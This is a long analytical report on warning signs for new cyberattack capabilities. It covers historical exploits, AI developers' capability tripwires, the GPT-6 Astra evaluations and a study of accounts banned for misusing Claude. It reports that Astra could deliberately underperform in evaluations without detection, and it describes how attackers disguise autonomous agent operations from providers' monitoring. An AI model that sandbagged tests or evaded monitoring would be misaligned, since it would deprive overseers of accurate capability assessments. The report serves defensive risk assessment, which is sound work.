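EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in how Windows shares files. The US National Security Agency (NSA) developed it and kept it secret, for more than five years according to the Washington Post. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which had been publishing stolen NSA tools since the previous August, put EternalBlue on the internet.

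Four weeks later, on 12 May, hackers whom the US and British governments link to North Korea released WannaCry, a worm that used EternalBlue to spread ransomware. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted over 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, and the health service estimated that hospitals had cancelled over 19,000 appointments.

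NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine and disguised it as ransomware, but it was built to destroy data. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, which put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. US prosecutors later named three other victims that together lost nearly $1 billion. NotPetya also stole passwords and used them to spread, so it could reach computers that already had Microsoft's fix.

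The NSA could already break into unpatched Windows machines with the exploit before it leaked. As far as anyone knows, the leak gave North Korea's hackers an ability they had not had. This is less clear for Russia's hackers, who had other ways to spread their malware and might have managed a similar attack without the leak. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that WannaCry's effects also depended on North Korea's aims, the state of the NHS's computers and the maturity of Bitcoin.

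The world recognised WannaCry within hours, but warning signs had been visible for weeks. In late April, researchers scanning the internet found tens of thousands of computers carrying a backdoor from the same leak as EternalBlue, the exploit WannaCry used. The security firm Proofpoint later discovered that criminals had been using EternalBlue to install cryptocurrency-mining software since 2 May at the latest. The NHS's IT body had told hospitals in March and April to install the fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024) describes a precedent, the Conficker worm, which had built a huge network of hijacked Windows machines about nine years before WannaCry through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed.

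An indicator could more plausibly have changed the outcome in this case than in the other four. A powerful exploit was public, many machines were still vulnerable to it, and attackers had started using it.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge, 2016

Some demonstrations are not soon followed by attacks. On 4 August 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems attacked and defended software they had never seen. They found flaws, wrote exploits and repaired their own programs for about ten hours with no human help. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million.

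An observer could reasonably have expected criminals to be using such systems within a year or two. They didn't, and several things were missing.

The contest ran on a purpose-built operating system that let programs make only seven kinds of system request, compared with more than 300 on Linux. This removed most of the complexity that makes real software hard to analyse. Mayhem was also still worse than the best human teams. It later played 14 of them at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

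The machines also covered only a small part of an attack. They did not have to choose a victim, move through an unfamiliar network, avoid being noticed or collect a ransom. And criminals had little reason to pay for such machines. Each finalist ran on about a thousand processor cores, while a gang could rent a kit of old exploits for a few hundred dollars and still find plenty of victims with unpatched software.

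DARPA's 2016 contest accurately showed what machines would do, but the capabilities it lacked took about ten years to arrive. In 2025, finalists in the follow-up contest used language models on real open-source software and found 18 genuine flaws, as well as 54 that the organisers had planted. In 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that Claude Mythos Preview had produced exploits overnight.

### Patterns across the cases

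| Case | Last part to arrive | Kind of first sign | Time to recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | A large network of similar machines | Technical | Under ten hours |
| Toolkits | Packaging that others could use | Organisational | About eight years after Metasploit's release, though CERT had seen the trend before it |
| Stuxnet | Detailed knowledge of one plant | Physical | About three years |
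| Ransomware | An easy way to collect large payments | Economic | Two months for CryptoLocker, years for the full scale |
| EternalBlue | A leak of a finished exploit | Organisational, then technical | Hours after WannaCry began, four weeks after the leak |

In all five cases, most of the parts existed before anybody combined them. This is of limited use as a warning sign, because the parts also existed for many attacks that never happened. The Cyber Grand Challenge suggests it is more useful to ask what an attacker still lacks. For many years, ransomware attackers lacked a good way to get paid. An analyst who knew that could have watched payment systems and focused less on improvements in encryption.

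Whether an invention matters more than a leak or a packaged tool depends on what the analyst is trying to predict. Morris and the makers of Stuxnet built something original, and no toolkit would have produced either attack. But inventions didn't necessarily spread. After analysts understood Stuxnet, four years passed before Germany's cybersecurity agency reported that hackers had physically damaged a steel mill. Stuxnet's code was public, but the part that did the damage fitted only one kind of plant. EternalBlue worked on ordinary Windows computers everywhere, and others were using it within weeks of its leak. Leaks and packaged tools, such as the ready-made agent frameworks that Google warned about in 2026, are therefore more promising signs that many actors are gaining a new capability.

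Only the Morris worm had a purely technical first sign. Analysts who looked only for unfamiliar code would have missed the attempts to buy exploits for Blackhole and the falling number of centrifuges, and they would have seen nothing remarkable in Metasploit's 11 exploits.

### The trouble with famous cases

These five cases are well known because something large happened. Choosing cases this way makes the warning signs look more reliable than they are, since it leaves out the times when the same signs appeared and nothing followed.

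Microsoft fixed BlueKeep, another Windows flaw, in May 2019 and warned that a worm could use it, as WannaCry had used EternalBlue. The NSA issued its own warning, scans found nearly a million exposed computers, and in September Metasploit's developers published an exploit. Similar signs had preceded WannaCry, but this time no global outbreak followed. In November, attackers made a clumsy attempt to install cryptocurrency miners, which crashed many of the machines. Organisations that rushed to install the fix still acted sensibly, because installing it took little effort and the possible damage was great, but anyone who treated the signs as a forecast of a global outbreak was wrong.

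Choosing famous cases also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed. Stuxnet stayed hidden for years and might have remained so for longer if it had not spread so widely. Quieter operations may have introduced new capabilities without being recorded, so the average recognition time in the table is probably shorter than the true average.

To learn how reliably an indicator predicts a new kind of attack, someone would have to collect every case in which it appeared and count how many led to one. Existing records make this hard. Gekker and colleagues note that knowledge of past operations is scattered across incident reports, academic studies and threat-intelligence products that describe events in different ways, and they propose a shared dataset that would record the same facts about each operation. Without such a dataset, analysts can use past cases to decide where to look for a new capability,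 but not to estimate how often a given sign is a false alarm.

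## Setting tripwires on what AI models can do

In all five historical cases, most parts of the new attack existed before anyone combined them. With AI, developers and government institutes can measure one of those parts directly by testing how well a model can hack, often before its public release. But people who see an early sign can always find a reason to wait, as the experts who dismissed Metasploit as a toy did. A tripwire makes waiting harder because people choose in advance a threshold for some indicator and the response that follows when the indicator reaches it.

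AI companies write their tripwires as if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, and if necessary it will delay the model's release or development until it does. For instance, if a model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure ordinary users could not easily get that help. These commitments let a company prepare costly protections early without holding back models that don't need them.

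### Choosing the capability

Karnofsky, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes five criteria for a good tripwire:

1. There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability would put society at greater risk than it already faces.
2. Reducing the risk could take difficult protections, such as preventing skilled spies from stealing the model. If a cheap measure would do, the company should simply adopt it now.
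3. Without those protections, the damage could be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.
4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a test.
5. Models might gain the capability relatively soon.

The third criterion excludes a lot, because it counts only the damage left after people have reacted. A model that was very good at fraud might not meet it, since banks would probably improve their fraud detection after the first incidents.

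Two of Karnofsky's six proposed tripwires concern hacking. A model crosses the first if it could raise a moderately resourced state's remote hacking to the level of the top intelligence services, especially for stealing AI models or disabling critical infrastructure on a large scale. A model crosses the second if it could dramatically speed up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new security flaws. The first describes a capability that would be new to the state, though the top services already have it. The second concerns speed, which matters if new exploits arrive faster than vendors can fix the flaws.

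Karnofsky admits that the case for these two is probably weaker than for some of the others. NotPetya caused $10 billion in damage by one estimate, but many years pass without an attack of that size. Models may also help defenders at least as much as attackers.

Karnofsky suggests using a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that is practical to run, to find out whether a model has crossed a tripwire. For the first hacking tripwire, people as skilled as a mid-level state's hackers would use the model to attack consenting organisations and try to match what the top services have done. For the second, researchers who hunt for flaws would get early access to the model, and the testers would see whether they found and exploited flaws much faster.

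Such tests are slow and expensive, so developers mostly run easier ones. If a model fails an easy test of something the limit eval requires, it would fail the limit eval too. Once a model passes the easy test, the developer can't learn much more from it. A model that passes the limit eval itself might still be less useful in a real attack than in the test, but no harder test remains to check this. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

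### The companies' thresholds

Most large AI developers have published a framework that specifies which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, compared the frameworks of the Forum's members in February. The table combines some entries from that comparison with OpenAI's two levels.

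| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets | How much of the work the model automates |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | What the model achieves alone |
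| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 (February 2026) | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Added harm |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations (early February 2026) | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Help to attackers, or automation |
| Amazon (February 2026) | Let a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what other public tools allow | What a person achieves with the model |
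| Meta, Cyber 1 (February 2026) | Break into a company network that follows best practice, from start to finish | The outcome of an attack |

A "hardened" system has extra layers of protection switched on. An outsider could check Meta's threshold fairly easily by building such a network and letting the model attack it. Google DeepMind's wording requires a forecast of how much harm attackers would do, and testing a model isn't enough to make that forecast.

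According to the Forum, most frameworks use variations on two tripwires. In one, a model significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks. In the other, it carries out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as an important marker. The companies have not agreed on how much help is "significant" or what counts as a well-protected target.

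The focus on novices may be a mistake. The Forum found that the frameworks generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, and only some distinguish between low and moderate skill. As discussed earlier, CrowdStrike judged that moderately resourced groups were likely to gain the most. A model that is still of little use to a novice might let such a group do something it had never managed before. Amazon's threshold and Karnofsky's first one are better suited to detecting this.

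The companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends what to do, and the company's leadership decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them.

The companies can also change the rules. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the version of 24 February 2026 as a substantial update. The Anthropic threshold in the table predates that update, so its wording may no longer apply. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its own framework, less than two weeks after it first suspected that a model had reached the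 top level. Companies may have good reasons to revise their frameworks, since the early ones were guesses, but a tripwire is a weaker commitment if a company can move it just as a model approaches. Some governments now require developers to publish their frameworks, which at least makes such changes visible.

### Astra crosses the line

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High capability level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical.

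OpenAI responded before it was certain. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. By then it was also dealing with the July breach of Hugging Face by other OpenAI models, after which it had paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

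On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold. The release began two days later, 27 days after the first warning, starting with selected organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers would get access within days, while the most advanced hacking abilities would stay with a small group of trusted testers.

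The commitment therefore had real effects, but it delayed the model by weeks rather than keeping it off the market. Whether that was enough depends on the safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with prompts written to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters back up these refusals, which would not be enough by themselves because a patient attacker can try many prompts.

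Anthropic has relied more on restricting who can use its strongest hacking models. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave a group of organisations that protect critical software access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had written exploits overnight for engineers without security training. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the restrictions as of October. Its publicly available models block most hacking work, and security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access. At the end of November, the company postponed its newest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

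### How the tests work

A good test focuses on the work that holds attackers back. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind started with more than 12,000 recorded attempts to misuse AI for hacking. They derived seven typical attack chains from these, including phishing and attacks that overload a website. They then looked for the bottlenecks in each chain and built 50 challenges around them.

Challenges of this kind usually hide a string of text, called a flag, inside a vulnerable system. The model passes if it breaks in and returns the flag, so a computer can grade the result. But the challenges quickly become too easy as models improve. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models' scores on one set of flag challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal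 flag test because the models could solve nearly all of it.

Other tests require the model to link many steps together. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs them on simulated networks called cyber ranges. Digital Today describes AISI's results for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. One range imitates a 32-stage intrusion into a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it without help in two of ten attempts. No model had completed a second range, which imitates industrial control systems. On AISI's separate set of shorter tasks, GPT-5.5 scored above Mythos Preview's 68.6%. In one of these tasks, it took under 11 minutes to work out how a program functions without its source code, which might take a human expert about 12 hours.

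The hardest tests use real software with no planted flaw. Irregular, a security company that OpenAI gave early access to the model, used 226 such challenges on current software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports these results alongside OpenAI's own.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Attack real, current products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
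| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attacks with many stages | 27% on average | 59% on average |
| Evasion tasks (Irregular) | Avoid detection | 51% | 52% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break through software similar to that used in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench (run by OpenAI) | Work out how a program functions without its source code, in up to four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

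Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by how difficult it expected them to be. Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" ones but only 30% of the "Medium" ones, so human estimates of difficulty are a poor guide to where a model will fail. Irregular also estimated that each success would cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol if both models had the same price per token. A fall in cost can matter as much as a rise in skill, as the earlier example of small ransomware victims showed.

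OpenAI came closest to a limit eval when its experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. The experts monitored the work for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra had the source code, standard tools and up to 64 copies of itself working on parts of the problem. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It took full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

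Irregular's findings fit the Critical label less well. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven most difficult challenges. The two companies attacked different targets in different conditions, so both results can be right. But OpenAI defines its threshold in terms of "many" hardened systems, and its account of the expert tests covers only two targets, so the declaration rested partly on judgement. It was probably the right call, because some delay from declaring slightly early is better than the risk that attackers get the capability before anyone has prepared.

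The expert tests also differ from what Karnofsky proposed. They measured what Astra can do alone rather than uplift, which is how much better a particular group would do with Astra than with the other tools the group has.

### When the tests mislead

Tests can overstate the danger. Many have no defenders to detect and respond to an intruder, so a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. On Irregular's tests, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws in self-contained tasks, but only about half the time at evasion, where it was hardly better than its predecessor. Real attackers who use agents have a similar weakness, since they tend to give up stealth for speed. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of danger to a company with nobody monitoring its network at night than to a bank with a full security team.

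A model may also recall an answer from its training data instead of working it out. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI suspected that this kind of recall had inflated the score, so it built a second version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Recall therefore doesn't explain most of the improvement.

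Developers usually run these tests with safeguards off or reduced. This is the right way to find out what a model can do, but the scores overstate how much help an ordinary customer gets.

Tests can also understate the danger, which is worse in an early warning than overstating it. A model with poor scaffolding may fail because it forgets what it has tried or can't run the right tool. An attacker who later writes better scaffolding can get more out of the same model, so a reassuring result at release can become out of date. Karnofsky says testers should try to get the model as close to the dangerous capability as a skilled user could. OpenAI tried to do this by using 64 cooperating copies, since a single copy with basic tools might have failed.

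Low success rates can be misleading too. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated corporate intrusion in only 20% of attempts. If a criminal used it once against each of five companies with similar networks, and each attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Criminals who don't care which company they rob can tolerate a high failure rate, but a spy who needs one particular ministry's files can't, because a failed attempt may alert the ministry.

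Most tests also leave out the human attacker. A model that gets stuck at stage 20 of 32 fails the test, but a competent hacker could help it past that stage and let it continue. A model might also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in evaluations without being caught, it succeeded. There is no sign that Astra did this in the hacking tests, where it broke records, but its ability to do so would make a future model's low score less reassuring.

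These problems make a high score stronger evidence than a low one. If a model exploits an unknown flaw in a real browser, it has that ability regardless of what the test left out, but a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools, more attempts or a person's help.

### How long until attackers have it

A test gives early warning only if some time passes before attackers can do the same thing. The available dates allow a rough estimate.

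Language models found previously unknown flaws in real software in the final of DARPA's second contest, in August 2025. Nine months later, in May 2026, Google announced its first zero-day exploit probably built with AI's help. The real gap was shorter, because the attacker must have built the exploit before Google found it. The comparison is also imperfect, since finding a flaw is only part of writing an exploit.

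AI was misused for multi-stage intrusions before a model passed a test of whether it could complete one alone. In 2025, Anthropic caught spies who had Claude do 80 to 90% of the work, months before GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-stage intrusion in 2026. This was possible because the spies could do the remaining 10 to 20% themselves, while the test required the model to do everything. Anyone who waited for a model to pass that test would have missed the first serious case.

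Attacks by agents alone also came soon, five months or less after AISI compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. The comparison can't be older than April 2026, when Anthropic first gave outsiders access to Mythos, and by September ITPro had described agents stealing login details on a mass scale. However, the cloud system they broke into may have been easier to attack than AISI's network.

The ten-year gap between DARPA's first contest in 2016 and comparable attacks is a poor guide to how long that gap would be today, because current tests use ordinary software and the models are commercial products.

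Attackers may have to wait longer for capabilities that exist only in restricted models, such as the ability to break into hardened systems. Google's Hultquist observed that attackers still mostly use known flaws, so few seem to have this ability or to need it. But one company's restriction only lasts until another company or an open-weight developer catches up. AISI noted that several developers were producing models with advanced attack skills one after another, and open-weight models are only months behind. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, calls the present a "defender's window", a limited time before advanced hacking abilities become widely available.

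On this evidence, defenders should expect less than a year between a convincing test and the first misuse, and should not count on even six months. The estimate rests on three loosely matched comparisons, each of which dates the misuse from when somebody discovered or described it, which is later than when it began. The estimate also concerns the first attackers to succeed, and most gangs will take longer.

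A few months may not be enough time to prepare. The Glasswing partners had been using Mythos for half a year when Anthropic (2026) wrote in October that they had uncovered many flaws but that the programme had not yet reduced the risk enough. Defenders therefore have to allow for the time their response takes when they set a tripwire. Suppose a hospital group needs nine months to move its old equipment onto a separate network, and attackers gain a capability five months after a test first shows it. If the group waits for the test result, its equipment is exposed for four months. To be ready in time, it has to start four months before that result, which means acting on an easier test that models are likely to pass first. Models may not pass the easier test much earlier, though, since OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on one test in three months.

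## Looking for a shift in how attackers use AI accounts

A test shows what a model can do, but not whether attackers have started to use it that way. AI companies can check their account records for signs of such use. If criminals who used to ask for help writing malware start asking for help operating inside other people's networks, the records may show the change before anyone recognises a new kind of attack.

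Guru and colleagues looked for such a change in their 832 banned accounts, which Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found. They summarised what each user had done, identified the separate actions and matched them to ATT&CK. This gave them 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques. They then compared the first half of the study year (March 2025 to March 2026) with the second.

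### How the risk score works

Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts. The table applies the score to two invented accounts. One belongs to a developer who used the model to build working ransomware but, as far as anyone can tell, has never deployed it. The other belongs to a fraudster who used the model to write phishing emails that fooled a few people.

| Part | What earns points | Maximum | Ransomware developer | Fraudster |
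|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection | 35 | 25 | 18 |
| Vulnerability | A model able to provide the harm requested, and a tool that lets it act automatically | 35 | 30 | 18 |
| Impact | Actual or possible consequences | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | | 100 | 55 | 51 |

"Vulnerability" here means the model's contribution to the harm and has nothing to do with flaws in software.

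Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact because an attack fails if any of them is missing. If an analyst multiplied the scores in the table, each as a fraction of its maximum, the developer would get 25/35 × 30/35 × 0/30 = 0 and the fraudster would get 18/35 × 18/35 × 15/30 = 0.13, or 13 out of 100. An investigator working down a list of multiplied scores would start with the fraudster and might never reach the developer, who comes first when the scores are added.

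Guru and colleagues chose addition to catch people like the developer before any harm occurred. They also had in mind an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and ends up with an exploit that could spread by itself. This user has no malicious intent, so multiplication would again give zero, even though the model has produced something dangerous.

The score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't measure uplift, because nobody compared what the users did with Claude to what they could have done without it. A veteran spy who saves a week of work could outscore a novice who gets into a network for the first time, even though only the novice has a new capability. Higher scores are therefore a reason to look for new capabilities, but they don't prove that attackers have them.

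### What changed during the year

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half-year to 56% in the second. Most accounts in the second half were medium risk, so the change was mainly a shift out of the lowest tier rather than a large increase in the highest-risk accounts.

Guru and colleagues don't say what score separates low from medium. If many accounts sit just below that score, a small rise in scores can sharply increase the share above it. For example, if the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, a rise of about six points in the average would take the share from 33% to 56%. Six points out of 100 is a real change, but it sounds much less dramatic than a 1.7-fold increase.

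The users' requests changed less than the scores. Account discovery, which means listing the valid usernames on a system, rose by 8.9%, and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%. Help with developing attack tools and other capabilities fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes fit a move from preparing attacks to carrying them out inside a network. But preparation was still far more common, with 69% of the accounts seeking help with developing capabilities over the whole year. Gaining higher privileges, moving laterally through a network, stealing data and causing damage together made up only 8.7% of the observations.

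Lateral movement was the best single marker of a risky account. The 54 accounts (6.5%) that used Claude for it averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The riskiest accounts were three to five times as likely as the rest to use Claude for tasks such as extracting stored passwords or planting a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder send commands to a hacked web server.

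This link is partly built into the score, because an intruder already inside a victim's network is likely to earn points for impact, and the researchers write that such techniques carry the highest risk weight. Lateral movement is also too rare to explain most of the risk. The two half-year shares imply that between 279 and 467 of the 832 accounts scored medium or higher. Even if all 54 lateral-movement accounts were among them, at least four in five of the riskier accounts didn't use Claude for lateral movement, so a provider that sees no lateral movement could still have many risky accounts.

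Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. The correlation between them was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques did no better, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. According to Guru and colleagues, a range of 16 techniques might have suggested a well-resourced and mature operation five years ago, but it is now the median for a banned account.

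### What a list of techniques leaves out

The highest-scoring account received the full 100 points and belonged to the spies behind the campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025. Their 30 techniques did not make them stand out.

The count was so unremarkable because a list of techniques doesn't show who chose the steps or how quickly one followed another. Suppose two gangs attack the furniture maker. Both scan its server, exploit a flaw, steal a password, log in to a second machine and copy the files. In one gang, a hacker reads every result and asks the model for the next command. In the other, an agent carries out all five steps and chooses on its own which machine to try next. An analyst would record the same five techniques for both gangs.

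This is hard to fix because each technique in MITRE's catalogue is a single action, while orchestration is the work of choosing actions and linking them together. MITRE's *Contribute* explains that the catalogue takes only behaviour seen in real attacks, and that an example doesn't get a new entry if an existing technique covers it. The spies' campaign was a real attack, but every step in it already had an entry.

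MITRE has since added several entries about AI, though apparently none for orchestration. The study used the version before that of April 2026, which had come out five weeks earlier. According to Hermes Codex's *mitre attack v19 analysis*, the April version introduced techniques for querying public AI services and for generating content, as well as an entry for the espionage campaign. A copy of that entry published by the security company Glexia mentions agents that worked "with minimal human involvement", but in the description, not the list of techniques. The number of techniques also depends on who counts them, since the entry's list has 26 rows and Anthropic counted 30 techniques.

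Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks nine additions in the October version. An entry for orchestration would fit best under "execution", the tactic for running malicious code. The only new techniques there are direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system harmful instructions openly or hides them in something it reads. In both, the attacker works through an AI system that belongs to someone else. MITRE's separate catalogue of AI-related attacks, ATLAS, comes closer with an entry, reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Deploy AI Agent*, for attackers who launch agents inside a victim's environment. But the spies directed their agent from outside, so this entry doesn't quite describe them either.

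Changes to the catalogue can also create false trends. In April, MITRE split the tactic "defense evasion", which had appeared in 84.4% of the accounts in the study, into "stealth" and "defense impairment". If a provider compared old and new records without converting them to the same categories, the most common tactic would seem to have disappeared.

### Better detection or riskier attackers?

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. How much would detection have had to improve to explain the whole rise?

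Suppose 600 low-risk and 300 riskier accounts misuse Claude in each half-year, and nothing about the attackers changes. In the first half-year, Anthropic catches a third of each group, so riskier accounts make up 100 of the 300 in its sample, or 33%. For that share to reach 56% in the second, Anthropic would have to catch 250 riskier accounts while still catching only 200 low-risk ones. Riskier accounts would then be two and a half times as likely to be caught as low-risk ones, up from equally likely. That would be a big improvement in six months, but a conceivable one for a company that had just discovered a major espionage campaign and knew what to look for.

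Including only accounts that Anthropic knew in detail could have had a similar effect. Running an agent inside a network leaves a long record of commands and results, much more than a request for one phishing email does. The sample therefore probably overstates how common live intrusions are among all banned accounts. If investigators also got better at reconstructing live intrusions during the year, the sample would overstate the increase too.

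The rise doesn't seem to come merely from investigators recording more about every account, because that should have increased the number of techniques per account, and the median was 16 in both halves. A general switch to agents doesn't explain it well either. The scoring gives more points for tools that let the model act automatically, but users who stuck to the chat window had much the same risk profiles as those who used Anthropic's coding agent or connected their own programs to Claude.

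The rise could also be real, and matter to victims, even if the attackers had not changed. The score takes into account how capable the model is of providing harmful help, so an attacker who made the same request in both halves could score higher the second time if Anthropic had released a better model in between.

The findings about skill are less reliable than they look, because Claude did the grading. It judged each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, including how much expertise the work required and whether the tools were custom-made. But when an agent does the hard part, the record mixes the agent's expertise with the user's, so Claude may overrate a novice who has a good agent and underrate an expert who only types "keep going". These errors would weaken any correlation between skill and risk. The correlation would also be weaker if Anthropic mostly notices accounts that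 are either very skilled or very harmful, because the data would then be missing the harmless beginners who would have strengthened it.

The study also tracks accounts rather than attackers. One gang can split its work among five accounts that each look harmless, or write its malware with Claude and run the intrusion with an open-weight model. If Anthropic's filters blocked more malware requests in the second half, that could also explain some of the 12% fall in capability development.

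So better detection could account for much of the rise in risk scores and for the modest shift towards work inside networks. It is a weaker explanation for the cases where users had a model carry out successive stages of an intrusion, or where people whom Anthropic graded as having low or middling skill used one in live operations, because detection only reveals such activity. But it can make an old practice look new, so these cases are better evidence that the behaviour exists than that it is spreading.

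A provider could reduce this uncertainty by running its current detectors on stored records from earlier periods. If they find many live intrusions that the old detectors missed, at least part of the apparent trend comes from better detection. If those records no longer exist, the provider can keep one old detector running unchanged and compare only what that detector catches over time.

### Three indicators for a provider

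**Help inside live networks.** A provider can count the accounts that send output from someone else's machine to the model and then ask it to find users, steal passwords or reach the next system (lateral movement). It should count these three kinds of request together because lateral movement alone is rare. If a provider examines 400 accounts every half-year and 6.5% of them involve lateral movement, it should expect about 26, but chance would usually produce anything from 16 to 36. A rise to 33 could therefore easily be chance, but a rise to 50 would need an explanation.

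Some of these accounts will belong to security professionals testing a client's network or students using a practice network, so the provider has to check who owns the targeted machines. Even a confirmed rise could reflect an efficiency gain, because skilled intruders may be using AI for work they used to do themselves.

Anthropic warns that late-stage use is "already eroding" as a way to identify the most dangerous users, because ordinary users are starting to do the same things. This makes it harder for investigators to decide which account to look at first. It matters less when analysts want to know whether attackers as a whole are changing, because they are trying to measure the spread of late-stage use.

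For each account, a provider can record how many attack stages the model completes between one human message and the next. Coding agents routinely run many commands in a row, including Claude Code, which 80% of the accounts in the study misused, so a long run alone isn't suspicious. But a run that goes from exploring a stranger's network to stealing passwords to entering a second machine, with no human message in between, is much rarer in legitimate work.

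Attackers can make an autonomous operation look like a conversation by having a script send "continue" every few seconds, so the provider should also check whether the replies arrive faster than a person could read the output. Attackers can also split an operation into small, innocent-looking tasks and give each to a separate session. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing ways to detect multi-step autonomous execution and the model's decisions about where to go next. A positive result would show autonomy, which is not by itself a new capability.

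**Low-skilled accounts doing late-stage work** are the best of the three signs for finding a capability that is new to an actor, because unskilled intruders used to get stuck moving through an unfamiliar network. The study offers the least evidence on this sign. Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skill users in live operations during the second half-year, but they give no number. A table of skill by attack stage for each half-year would be more useful than the overall risk score.

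The provider would need a better measure of users' skill for this. It could grade users on what they write before the model helps them, the questions they ask and whether they notice the model's mistakes, and have people check a sample of the grades. It would then have to ask whether these users could have hired someone to do the same job.

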